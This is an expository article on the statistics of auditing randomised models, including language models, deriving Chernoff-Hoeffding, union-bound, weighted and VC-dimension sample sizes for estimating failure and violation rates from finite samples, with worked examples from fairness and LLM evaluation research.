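# Estimating a randomised model's audit-failure rates from finite samples: Chernoff-Hoeffding, VC-dimension and Sauer's lemma bounds

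## The model, the tests and the rates to be estimated

An audit of a machine-learning model estimates how often the model fails. No auditor can run a model on every input it will encounter, so the auditor draws a finite sample of inputs, records the outputs and counts the failures. Statistical learning theory studies how well a finite sample represents the distribution it came from, and it gives a sample size at which the observed failure rate is close to the true rate. A Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality bounds the chance that one observed rate is far from the true rate. A union bound adds up these chances over a list of tests. Sauer's lemma extends the sum to infinite families of tests, provided that their VC dimension, a measure of the family's richness, is finite.

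All three tools are decades old, and researchers in algorithmic fairness have combined them for audits. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) does this for audits over very many subgroups of a population. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020, first circulated in 2019) does it for classifiers that decide partly at random. The same mathematics applies to audits of language models, because a language model is also a random system that the auditor can only sample.

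### Two descriptions of a randomised model

A randomised model M takes an input x and draws its output y at random. It can be described directly by the probability M(y | x) of each possible output y for every x. Chatbots have this form. A neural network turns the text so far into a probability distribution over tokens (words or pieces of words), a sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and these steps repeat until the sampler draws an end marker. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for a refund on an order. Under identical conditions, an inconsistent agent might approve the request on three attempts out of five and deny it on the other two.

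The other description is a mixture of deterministic models. The randomised model draws one of them, h, from a probability distribution D and outputs h(x). Loan classifiers in the fairness literature often have this form. Suppose D puts weight 0.5 on a classifier that approves both Alice and Bob, 0.3 on one that approves only Alice, and 0.2 on one that rejects both. Alice's chance of a loan is then 0.8 and Bob's is 0.5.

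Each description converts into the other. Given the mixture, M(y | x) is the total weight that D gives to rules with h(x) = y. To build a mixture from M, we draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. For each x, we divide that interval into segments of length M(y | x), one for each possible output y, and output the y whose segment contains u. The rule is deterministic once u is fixed, and over random u every output has the right probability. *Heads or Tails* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, with one random number per token. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, likewise note that the prompt and the sampler's noise values together determine the whole response.

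On a real machine those noise values come from a pseudo-random generator. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) therefore separates a literal reading, in which the whole system is deterministic, from an idealised one, in which each token is a random draw. Sampling bounds rely on the idealised reading, so the auditor needs to let the model draw fresh noise for every input. Suppose a model fails half the time on each of two inputs. It could be an equal mixture of a rule that fails on both inputs and a rule that fails on neither, or of a rule that fails only on the first input and a rule that fails only on the second. Both mixtures give the same output distribution on each input, so an auditor who uses fresh draws doesn't need to know which one describes the model. But an auditor who fixes a single random seed for the whole audit is testing one deterministic rule,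 and under the first mixture will observe a failure rate of either 0 or 100 per cent.

### Tests, failure rates and violation rates

A test t takes an input and an output and returns 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A chatbot test might return 1 when the response reveals a customer's address, or when it denies a refund that the policy allows. The input may include a reference answer that the model never receives, so a test can also check whether the output is wrong. The failure rate of that test is the usual error rate. The test class T contains every test the auditor might apply, and the auditor fixes T before looking at the data.

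Let P be the distribution of inputs. On a particular input x, the model fails test t with probability

p(t, x) = Pr[t(x, y) = 1], where y is drawn from M(y | x).

The failure rate averages this over inputs:

F(t) = Pr[t(x, y) = 1] = E[p(t, x)], where x is drawn from P and y from M(y | x).

From n independent draws (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the auditor computes the observed rate

F̂(t) = (1/n) · [t(x₁, y₁) + … + t(xₙ, yₙ)].

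The accuracy ε is the largest gap between F̂(t) and F(t) that the auditor will tolerate. The confidence δ is the probability, over the draw of the sample, that the gap exceeds ε. If ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the observed rate lies within five percentage points of the true rate with probability at least 99%.

Some requirements concern individual inputs, and an average cannot express them. A regulator may demand that no applicant face more than a 15 per cent chance of a wrongful rejection. For a limit α, the violation rate is the fraction of inputs on which the failure probability exceeds the limit:

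V(t, α) = Pr[p(t, x) > α], where x is drawn from P.

The only randomness left in this formula is the choice of input, because p(t, x) already averages over the model's own draws. Two models on a population of two equally likely inputs, a and b, show how much the two rates can differ.

| | p(t, a) | p(t, b) | Failure rate F(t) | Violation rate, α = 0.15 | Violation rate, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
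| Even model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Uneven model | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both models fail one time in ten on average. If the limit is 0.15, the even model is fully compliant and the uneven one breaks the limit on half the population. If the limit is 0.05, the even model is worse because it breaks the limit on the whole population.

Violation rates also apply to pairs of inputs. If a stakeholder holds that Bob should do at least as well as Alice, the pair counts as a violation when Alice's approval probability exceeds Bob's by more than α. Here the gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and α = 0.1, so the pair is a violation. Jung and colleagues define violations by such gaps in probability rather than by who got the loan on a given day. Their training objective counts violations and also measures the excess over the limit, here 0.2.

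### Two sources of chance

An observed failure depends on which input the auditor drew and on which output the model then drew. For a single input and output, the variance of the test result splits accordingly:

F(t)(1 − F(t)) = Var[p(t, x)] + E[p(t, x)(1 − p(t, x))].

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first term on the right data noise and the second prediction noise. They are 0 and 0.09 for the even model, and 0.01 and 0.08 for the uneven model. The total is 0.09 for both, so with one output per input, the estimate of F(t) is equally precise for both models. However, the pass/fail results without their inputs also follow the same distribution for both models, so they give no information about which model breaks the limit.

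Seeing the inputs may not help. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) consider a population in which half the people have outcome probability 1 and the rest 0, but no efficient observer can tell the halves apart. To such an observer, the data look the same as if everyone had probability 1/2. They study outcomes that happen only once, such as five-year survival, whereas a chatbot's auditor can run the same input again.

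Repeated runs remove only one of the two kinds of noise. If the auditor draws K outputs for each of n inputs and averages them, the variance of the estimate is

(Var[p(t, x)] + E[p(t, x)(1 − p(t, x))] / K) / n.

With K = 10, the variance falls from 0.09/n to 0.009/n for the even model, but only to 0.018/n for the uneven one. Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that when the chance of a correct answer is spread uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and no number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds. An auditor who pools ten answers to one question as if they were ten independent draws will therefore overstate the precision of the result.

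Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, can reduce prediction noise, but it also produces a different model. Miller therefore advises against it unless the low-temperature model is the object of study. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is uniformly distributed between 1/3 and 1, so that its mean score is 2/3. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below one half becomes 0, which raises the mean score to 3/4. Zero temperature also does not guarantee repeatable behaviour. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that when the model always chose its most probable token, repeated runs of the same wording still differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of cases. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small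 Gemma model failed on about 5.4 per cent of runs at temperature 0 and 7.6 per cent at temperature 1.

Recent work on agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools, suggests that the uneven case is common. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes repeated runs of 50 tasks. Of the 24 tasks with at least one pass, only 12 passed every time. The average score over all tasks still barely changed between the original runs and the repeats, because tasks that got worse offset tasks that got better.

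Under this split, a reworded question is a new input x, so variation across wordings is part of P. In a sub-study with seven equivalent wordings per question and five samples of each, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* found that answers to different wordings disagreed more than repeated answers to the same wording, except for a model that got almost everything wrong on one benchmark. An auditor who samples one prompt a thousand times can estimate p(t, x) precisely at that x, but the estimate does not cover users who phrase the request differently.

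### Why one sample misleads about many tests

Suppose an auditor applies 1,000 tests to the same 200 outputs, every test has a true failure rate of 5 per cent, and the results are independent from test to test. The number of failures on each test has mean 10 and standard deviation √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1. For a test chosen in advance, the chance of 20 or more failures (an observed rate of at least 10 per cent) is about 0.0027. The chance that none of the 1,000 tests has 20 or more failures is (1 − 0.0027)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 7 per cent.

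So in 93 audits out of 100, at least one harmless test shows at least double its true failure rate. The highest failure count averages a little over 21, or 10.6 per cent, and about 44 tests show 8 per cent or more. The lowest observed rate is typically about 1 per cent, so a vendor who published only that result would understate the true rate. If the tests with the highest and lowest rates were each rerun on a fresh sample of 200, the expected rate for both would be 5 per cent.

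This example is close to a worst case because the tests are independent. If all 1,000 tests were copies of one another, the highest observed rate would be the same as the rate observed on any single test, and searching for it would do no harm. Real lists of tests fall somewhere between these two cases.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured the effect in searches for error patterns in a language model, such as a higher error rate on long questions. They shuffled the recorded errors 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern, and ran their search on each shuffle. In the setting with 41 candidate properties, the search flagged at least one pattern in 23.0 per cent of the shuffles. Checking the flagged patterns on held-out examples reduced this to 8.5 per cent. Holding data back reduces sensitivity, though, and the samples were already small, with 55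 examples for the search and 60 for the check. At that size, the groups' error rates had to differ by 46 to 47 percentage points for the procedure to confirm a real pattern four times in five.

Uniform convergence is the alternative that keeps the whole sample in use. Compare two guarantees:

For each t in T: Pr[|F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε] ≤ δ.

Pr[some t in T has |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε] ≤ δ.

In the example with 1,000 tests and ε = 0.05, the first holds with δ of about 0.0012, and the probability in the second is about 0.69. Only the second protects an auditor who chooses which test to report after seeing the results, because if the estimate for every test in T is within ε of the true rate, so is the estimate for the one the auditor picks.

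No sample size can guarantee accurate estimates for every conceivable test at once. For example, a test could return 1 on exactly the 200 input-output pairs in the sample and 0 on everything else. Its observed failure rate would be 100 per cent but, if pairs rarely repeat, its true rate would be close to zero. Kearns and colleagues make the same point about fairness, noting that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. They call such a complaint "overfitting" a fairness constraint. The auditor therefore has to restrict the set of tests T in advance, and the VC dimension measures how much restriction is enough.

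### Uniformity over tests and over models

So far the model has stayed fixed while the auditor chose among tests. In that setting, the required sample size doesn't depend on the model's complexity. A network with a trillion parameters needs the same sample size as a biased coin, as long as the developer froze the model before the auditor drew the sample.

The position changes when someone fitted the model to the audit data, or picked it from several candidates because it did well on them. Now the model depends on the sample, and the guarantee has to hold for every model that could have come out of the process:

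Pr[some M in the model class and some t in T have |F̂(M, t) − F(M, t)| > ε] ≤ δ.

This requirement is harder, and the fairness papers need it because their algorithms train a classifier and check its fairness on the same data. The bound in Kearns and colleagues therefore grows with the richness of both the class of classifiers and the class of groups.

On a public leaderboard, many models take the same test and the highest score is selected. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, with 173 models on it. Two models tied for the lead at 79.2 per cent, and selecting the highest score inflated it by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. By comparison, the median increase when the record rose during 2025 was 0.8 points. The estimated inflation was only about half the standard error of one such score, whereas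 the worst of the 1,000 tests above was more than three and a half standard errors from its true rate. Luck has much less effect on the leaderboard than across 1,000 independent tests because few of the 173 models were good enough to compete for first place, and models that attempt the same tasks tend to succeed and fail together.

A leaderboard shows its losing entries, but a developer may try k sibling models and publish only the winner. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) studies this case, in which an outside auditor has to assume a value for k and for how strongly the unseen siblings' scores are correlated. If the auditor draws a new sample after the developer has committed to one model, neither assumption is needed, and uniformity is again required only over the tests.

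## Sample sizes for one test and for a finite list of tests

The number of outputs an auditor needs depends on the accuracy ε, the confidence δ and the number of tests, but not on how many inputs the model will receive. The calculation starts with one test, which the auditor chooses before drawing the sample.

### A bound for one test

Write Zᵢ for the result t(xᵢ, yᵢ) of the test on the i-th output, and F for its failure rate F(t). Each Zᵢ equals 1 with probability F and 0 otherwise, and the n results are independent. The additive Chernoff-Hoeffding bound is

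Pr[|F̂ − F| ≥ ε] ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Sutherland (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities*, gives a short proof. It begins with Markov's inequality: if a quantity X is never negative, then Pr[X ≥ a] ≤ E[X]/a for any a > 0, since otherwise the large values alone would push the mean above E[X]. Applied to F̂ directly, this gives F/(F + ε), which doesn't improve as n grows. The trick is to apply it to the exponential of the error. For any λ > 0, F̂ − F is at least ε exactly when exp(λ·Σ(Zᵢ − F)) is at least exp(λnε), so

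Pr[F̂ − F ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−λnε) · (E[exp(λ(Z₁ − F))])ⁿ.

The n-th power appears because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. This is the only step that uses independence.

The next step bounds the expectation on the right, called the exponential moment. Let ψ(λ) = ln E[exp(λZ₁)] = ln(1 − F + F·exp(λ)). Then ψ(0) = 0, ψ′(0) = F, and ψ″(λ) = q(1 − q), where q = F·exp(λ)/(1 − F + F·exp(λ)). Since q lies between 0 and 1, ψ″(λ) is at most 1/4. By Taylor's theorem ψ(λ) ≤ λF + λ²/8, and therefore E[exp(λ(Z₁ − F))] ≤ exp(λ²/8), which does not depend on the unknown rate F.

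Together the two steps give Pr[F̂ − F ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−λnε + nλ²/8) for every λ > 0. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument applied to passes instead of failures covers an observed rate that is too low, and adding the two chances produces the factor 2. If we set 2·exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solve for n, we get

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For δ = 0.05 the numerator is ln 40 ≈ 3.69, so the auditor needs about 738 outputs for ε = 0.05 and about 4,611 for ε = 0.02. Halving ε quadruples the sample, but cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 adds only about 460 outputs at ε = 0.05.

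Long lists of tests are practical because the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound shrinks exponentially with n, so a much smaller δ requires relatively few extra outputs. Chebyshev's inequality, which applies Markov's inequality to the squared error, requires n ≥ 1/(4ε²δ). At ε = δ = 0.05 that is 2,000 outputs, not much worse than the 738 required by the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound. At δ = 0.00005 it is two million, against about 2,119. Sutherland makes the same comparison for an average with a normal distribution. At δ = 0.00001, the true error range is 4.4 standard errors on either side, while the Chernoff argument gives 4.9 and Chebyshev's inequality gives 316.2.

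The bound is still loose, mainly because it has to hold for every possible F. For 200 outputs and ε = 0.05, it limits the chance of an error above five percentage points to 2·exp(−1) ≈ 0.74. The actual chance is about 0.14 if F = 0.5 and about 0.0012 if F = 0.05. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) recounts that Hoeffding's 1963 bounds were not improved until Talagrand added missing factors in 1995. When the failure rate is low, though, bounds that take the rate into account, such as exact binomial bounds, reduce the required sample size more than these refinements do.

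### One output per input is enough for an average

An auditor can estimate a randomised model's average failure rate by running the model only once on each input. The proof requires only that the results are independent and that each equals 1 with probability F, and both conditions hold when the auditor draws a fresh input for each run. The auditor doesn't learn p(t, x) for any particular x, but doesn't need it to estimate F.

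One output per input is also the most precise way to spend a fixed number of outputs. Suppose the auditor can afford B outputs in total and takes K from each of B/K inputs. The variance of the estimate is then

(K·Var[p(t, x)] + E[p(t, x)(1 − p(t, x))])/B,

which grows with K unless every input has the same failure probability. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which concerns the fine-tuning of language models, puts this in terms of the correlation ρ between two results on the same input, here Var[p(t, x)]/(F(1 − F)). K outputs from one input are worth K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. For the even model, which fails 10 per cent of the time on both inputs, ρ = 0 and ten outputs are worth ten. For the uneven model, which fails 20 per cent of the time on one input and never on the other, ρ = 1/9 and ten outputs are worth five.

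Correlations in real evaluations can be much higher. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompts. The median correlation was 0.744, which makes five runs worth about 1.26 independent ones. On average, a model's runs either all succeeded or all failed on about 80 per cent of the problems, and repetition adds nothing on those problems. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14 per cent for the median model and 23 per cent for the most variable one. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature could leave more noise for repetition to remove.

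An audit can use one output from each of 5,000 inputs, because the prediction noise averages out across the inputs along with the data noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises evaluations that rely on a single generation. It attributes between 10.56 and 33.70 per cent of the variance in an open-ended task, thinking of uses for plastic bottles, to randomness within a model and prompt. The criticism is right for a comparison of two prompts with one output from each, but it doesn't apply to an audit with this many inputs.

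Several outputs per input do help when new inputs are expensive. Expert-written questions with checked answers, for example, may cost far more than a model call. If an input costs c₁ and an output costs c₂, the auditor should minimise the variance per unit of spending, and the best number of outputs per input is

K* = √( (E[p(t, x)(1 − p(t, x))]/Var[p(t, x)]) · (c₁/c₂) ).

For the uneven model the first ratio is 8, so if an input costs ten times as much as an output, K* is about 9. On the programming problems the ratio was about 0.28. Zhou and colleagues calculate that running the model more than once on each of these problems is worthwhile only if a problem costs more than about 3.5 model calls, and that five runs are optimal only if it costs as much as about 88 calls.

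An auditor can also run out of inputs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) works out how to divide a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, among questions, wordings and repeats. Questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, so the recommended plan uses every available question before adding new wordings. For tests that depend on a single token, Miller points out that the auditor can avoid repeated calls if the developer exposes the model's next-token probabilities. The auditor can then read p(t, x) directly from one call, which removes the prediction noise.

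Estimating ρ also requires at least two outputs per input. Estimating a violation rate generally requires repeated draws too, though estimating an average does not.

### Outputs that share an input

The sample sizes above no longer hold if the auditor counts outputs from the same input as separate samples. Suppose an auditor of the uneven model draws 10 inputs and takes 100 outputs from each. With n = 1,000, the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound would put the chance of an error of five points or more at no more than 1.4 per cent. But the estimate depends mostly on how many of the 10 draws are the bad input. The expected rate is 16 per cent if eight are and 4 per cent if two are. About one audit in eight misses by more than five points, which is well above the 1.4 per cent bound.

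The remedy is to average the K results on each input and treat each average as one observation. The averages are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have mean F, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with n equal to the number of inputs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses this layout, with 200 prompts and 8 responses to each from every model. By the Chernoff-Hoeffding formula at δ = 0.05, 200 averages give an accuracy of 9.6 percentage points. Counting all 1,600 responses as independent would give 3.4 points. The extra responses don't improve the accuracy given by the formula, because it has to cover a model that either always or never fails on a given prompt. They can narrow variance-based intervals, provided the resampling is done on whole prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals from pooled runs were about half as wide as they should be for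 new problems. For a claim about only those 99 problems, the same intervals were about twice as wide as they should be, because the choice of problems then adds no uncertainty.

Inputs can also be related to one another. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model when he allowed for this grouping, and 0.44 when he ignored it. A sample of customer requests has the same problem if many of them come from the same few customers. Repeated calls can also be linked through the service. In *GenOS*, a framework for checking AI code generators by repeated sampling, Priami (2026) notes that stateful caching undermines the independence that such bounds assume.

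### A finite list of tests

Now let the auditor apply N tests to the same n outputs. For each test, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The union bound says that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their chances, so

Pr[some t in T has |F̂(t) − F(t)| ≥ ε] ≤ 2N·exp(−2nε²).

This is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²).

The results of different tests may depend on one another in any way, since the union bound makes no assumption about that. Only the outputs have to be independent. For δ = 0.05 the formula gives these approximate sample sizes:

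| Number of tests N | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 4,611 |
| 1,000 | 2,119 | 13,246 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 21,880 |

A million tests need fewer than five times as many outputs as one test, because the chance of a misleading result falls exponentially with n. At ε = 0.02, every additional 866 outputs halve that chance for each test, so the list can double in length without raising the overall chance of a misleading result. Kearns and colleagues rely on this when they observe that data proportional to d/ε² is enough for the 2ᵈ groups that d protected attributes define. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define 1,048,576 groups, and about 21,940 outputs are enough to estimate, for every group at once, the share of the population that both belongs to the group and is wrongly rejected. The failure rate within a small group is harder to estimate, because few of the outputs concern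 it.

The same calculation applies to lottery audits. Alpay and Sarıoglu (2026), in *Auditing Combinatorial Randomness from Finite Transcripts*, examined 1,956 EuroMillions draws, each with 2,118,760 possible outcomes. The sample size required to detect an arbitrary departure from fairness grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, and a real lottery history doesn't contain enough draws. For a declared list of L statistics, the required sample size grows only with ln L.

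### Overlapping tests

The union bound loses very little when tests are independent. If each of 1,000 independent tests has a 0.005 per cent chance of misleading, the chance that at least one does is 4.88 per cent, and the union bound gives 5 per cent. The bound loses more when tests tend to mislead together. With 1,000 copies of one test, the auditor would draw 13,246 outputs when 4,611 would be enough.

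Near-copies of a test cause the same waste. Consider the 10,000 tests "the response is longer than k words" for k from 1 to 10,000. The union bound requires about 16,100 outputs at ε = 0.02. But neighbouring tests disagree only on responses of one length. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which applies to nested tests like these, covers all of them with 4,611 outputs, the same number as for a single test. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) gives an extreme case, where the list consists of every neural network that fits in 100 megabytes. Networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter count as separate entries, and the union bound requires about 28 billion samples for an accuracy of only 20 percentage points.

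An auditor who knows what the data would look like if nothing were wrong can avoid the loss by simulation. Alpay and Sarıoglu simulated fair lotteries and recorded the typical size of the largest deviation among all pairs of numbers, which automatically accounts for the overlap between pairs. With a union bound over all 1,225 pairs, they could have flagged only deviations above 5.3 percentage points, even though any given pair should appear in just 0.8 per cent of draws. An auditor of a language model usually has no such reference distribution to simulate.

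### Tests written in ordinary language

Many audits of language models use a judge, a second language model that reads the input and output and decides whether the output fails. A prompt specifies what the judge should look for. Suppose the auditor fixes the judge and its settings, so that the same prompt and output always produce the same verdict. Each prompt then defines one test, so the number of tests is the number of possible prompts.

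With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ prompts of exactly 50 tokens, and shorter prompts add a negligible number. The natural logarithm of this number is 50 × ln(100,000) ≈ 576. At ε = δ = 0.05, the union bound therefore requires (576 + 3.7)/0.005, or about 116,000 outputs, regardless of the judge's size. The auditor can then read all of the outputs, write whatever 50-token question looks most damaging, and still trust the judge's observed failure rate to be within five percentage points of the rate the same judge would report on the whole distribution. Each additional token of permitted length raises the requirement by about 2,300 outputs.

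Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, derive a bound of the same form for prompts that instruct a frozen model to do a task. They count a prompt as successful on a query if the model gives the reference answer a high enough probability, so each prompt again defines one pass/fail test. Their technique is more general than direct counting but has larger constants, so for 50 tokens and the same ε and δ, their formula gives about 1.9 million samples. They also show that the linear growth with prompt length is unavoidable in the worst case. Their theorem implies that, for some transformer and distribution of queries, 115 samples will almost certainly leave some 50-token prompt with an observed success rate at least 95 percentage points away from the true one. A real judge is far from this worst case because it gives the same verdicts for many rewordings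 of a question. The 10²⁵⁰ prompts therefore amount to far fewer distinct tests, but nobody has a count of those tests that could replace 10²⁵⁰ in the formula.

The bound from the full count is useless for small samples. With 200 outputs, it guarantees only that the error in a rate is at most 1.2, when that error can never exceed 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) raises this objection to bounds that treat all prompts alike, and argues for favouring some prompts over others in advance. The simplest way to do this is to write down a list of candidate prompts before the audit. With 1,000 prompts on the list, an auditor needs only about 2,119 outputs.

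### Unequal shares of δ

The union bound doesn't require every test to have the same chance of misleading. Before seeing the data, the auditor can give each test t a weight w(t) ≥ 0, with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow that test a failure chance of w(t)·δ. The total is still at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every test on the list satisfies

|F̂(t) − F(t)| ≤ √( ln(2/(w(t)·δ))/(2n) ).

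Equal weights of 1/N give the earlier formula. Suppose instead that an auditor has 10 tests that matter most and a million exploratory ones, and gives each set half of δ = 0.05. For an accuracy of 0.02, the important tests need about 8,360 outputs and the exploratory ones about 22,750, only about 870 more than with equal weights. With 22,750 outputs, the important tests are accurate to 1.2 percentage points and the rest to 2 percentage points.

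Weights also allow an infinite list of tests. If the j-th test has weight 1/(j(j + 1)), the weights sum to 1. The thousandth test needs about as many outputs as a test on an equally weighted list of a million tests.

For prompts, a language model can supply the weights, because the probabilities it assigns to complete texts add up to no more than 1. Suppose the tokens of a sensible judge prompt have a geometric mean probability of 1/20. A 50-token prompt then has weight 20⁻⁵⁰, and the required sample size for ε = 0.05 falls from about 116,000 to about 30,700. Garbled strings of tokens get much smaller weights and much worse guarantees, but auditors are unlikely to want to use them.

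Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, tried this on image classifiers that take a text description of each class as their prompt. They used a closely related bound from PAC-Bayes theory and took the weights from the language model LLaMA-7B. For a set of handwritten prompts on the ImageNet benchmark, the upper bound on the error rate was 44.8 per cent with equal weights and 31.9 per cent with the language model's weights. The error on test images was 25.6 per cent. With only 20 images per class of CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, equal weights gave a bound of 167.5 per cent, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100 per cent, and the language model's weights gave 63.4 per cent. Both bounds assume that the image model had not already trained on the images in the sample, which Akinwande and colleagues could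 not verify.

A search can also set the weights, if each candidate is tested on data that was not used to choose it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested claims about how language models compute their answers, such as the claim that a task depends on at most three attention heads (components that move information between tokens). To test a set of heads, they replaced its activity with activity from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. There were up to 10²⁶ possible sets. A search proposed candidates one at a time, and each received a weight based on its place in the order. They judged each candidate only on experiments run after it was proposed, so lucky earlier results could not count in its favour. The procedure confirmed 220 of 223 claims in seven models. Equal weights over all possible sets would have required a median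 of 3.4 times as many experiments, and more than ten times as many for 16 of the claims.

Unlike a fixed-sample audit, their method adds up evidence until there is enough and then stops, but the number of candidates enters in the same way, through the logarithm of the weight. In six small models, He and colleagues also tried the common practice of leaving out the correction, running every candidate on the same prompts and accepting the claim if any candidate's observed rate cleared the threshold. This accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

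He and colleagues also use a rule for the opposite kind of claim, that every candidate falls below a threshold. This rule needs no correction for the number of candidates, and it also applies to failure rates. Suppose an auditor certifies a model only if every test has an observed failure rate at least ε below some limit. If the model doesn't deserve the certificate, at least one test has a true rate above the limit. The auditor can wrongly certify the model only if the observed rate on that test is more than ε below its true rate. The chance of this is at most exp(−2nε²), however long the list of tests. At ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, about 3,745 outputs are enough. A longer list does give a good model more chances to be denied a certificate through bad luck on a single test.

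## Infinite families of tests: VC dimension and Sauer's lemma

The sample-size formula for N tests grows with ln N, so it gives no finite answer for an infinite family. Unequal weights help only if the auditor can put the tests in a numbered list, which is impossible for many natural families. Suppose a classifier gives every response a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and the auditor may choose any cut-off c and fail all responses that score above it. Each real number c between 0 and 1 defines a separate test, and no numbered list can contain them all.

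On 200 responses with different scores, however, these tests can produce only 201 sets of verdicts. Each cut-off c fails the j highest-scoring responses for some j from 0 to 200, and moving c within the gap between two neighbouring scores changes no verdicts. Tests that agree on every response in the sample have the same observed failure rate, so for observed rates the auditor effectively has 201 tests.

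The true rates of two such tests can still differ, because a response outside the sample may score between their cut-offs. The auditor therefore can't put N = 201 into the formula. The proof of the sample-size bound instead compares the sample with an imagined second sample, called the ghost sample. It then only has to consider patterns on a finite set of points, but it needs a limit on the number of those patterns.

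### Shattering and the VC dimension

Let a point z be an input-output pair (x, y). On m points z₁, …, zₘ, each test t produces a pattern of m verdicts, (t(z₁), …, t(zₘ)). The distinct patterns that T produces on these points form the induced family, which has at most 2ᵐ members. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) defines the growth function Π(m) as the largest number of patterns that T can produce on any m points. For the toxicity cut-offs, Π(m) = m + 1.

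A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible pattern on them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. To prove that a class has dimension d, one has to find a single set of d points that it shatters and show that it shatters no set of d + 1 points.

The cut-offs have VC dimension d = 1. They shatter any single response, since a low cut-off fails it and a high one passes it. They cannot shatter two responses, because no cut-off fails the lower-scoring one and passes the other.

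### Families an auditor might use

Suppose the auditor fails responses whose score lies in a chosen range, for example because a classifier's middling scores seem to go with a certain kind of error. These tests are intervals and have d = 2, because a range can pick out both, either or neither of two points but can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) extends the argument to unions of up to s intervals, which have dimension 2s. It also shows that tests with a separate range for each of k quantities, such as an age range combined with an income range, have dimension 2k.

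A linear rule on k numerical features f₁, …, f_k fails an output when b + w₁f₁ + … + w_k·f_k > 0, where the auditor chooses b and the weights. The family of all such rules has VC dimension k + 1. It shatters the set of k + 1 points consisting of the point whose features are all 0 and the k points with one feature equal to 1 and the rest 0. The first point gets the value b and the others get b + w₁, …, b + w_k, so the auditor can choose the sign of each value independently.

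No linear rule class on k features shatters k + 2 points. For any k + 2 points, there are numbers a₁, …, a_{k+2}, not all zero, that sum to zero and make the weighted sum of the points zero, because these conditions are k + 1 linear equations in k + 2 unknowns. We put the points with positive aᵢ in one group and those with negative aᵢ in another. After rescaling, some weighted average of the first group equals some weighted average of the second. A linear rule that gives every point in a group the same result also gives that result to any weighted average of them. So no linear rule can fail every point in the first group and pass every point in the second, because it would have to both fail and pass the average they share.

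Tests based on similarity have about the same dimension. An auditor might turn each output into an embedding, a list of k numbers that represents the text, and fail outputs whose embeddings are close to a chosen point. *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (Do, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) computes the dimension for several notions of closeness. For ordinary distance it is k + 1. For cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings, it is k if the auditor fixes the cut-off in advance and k + 1 if the auditor may choose it later.

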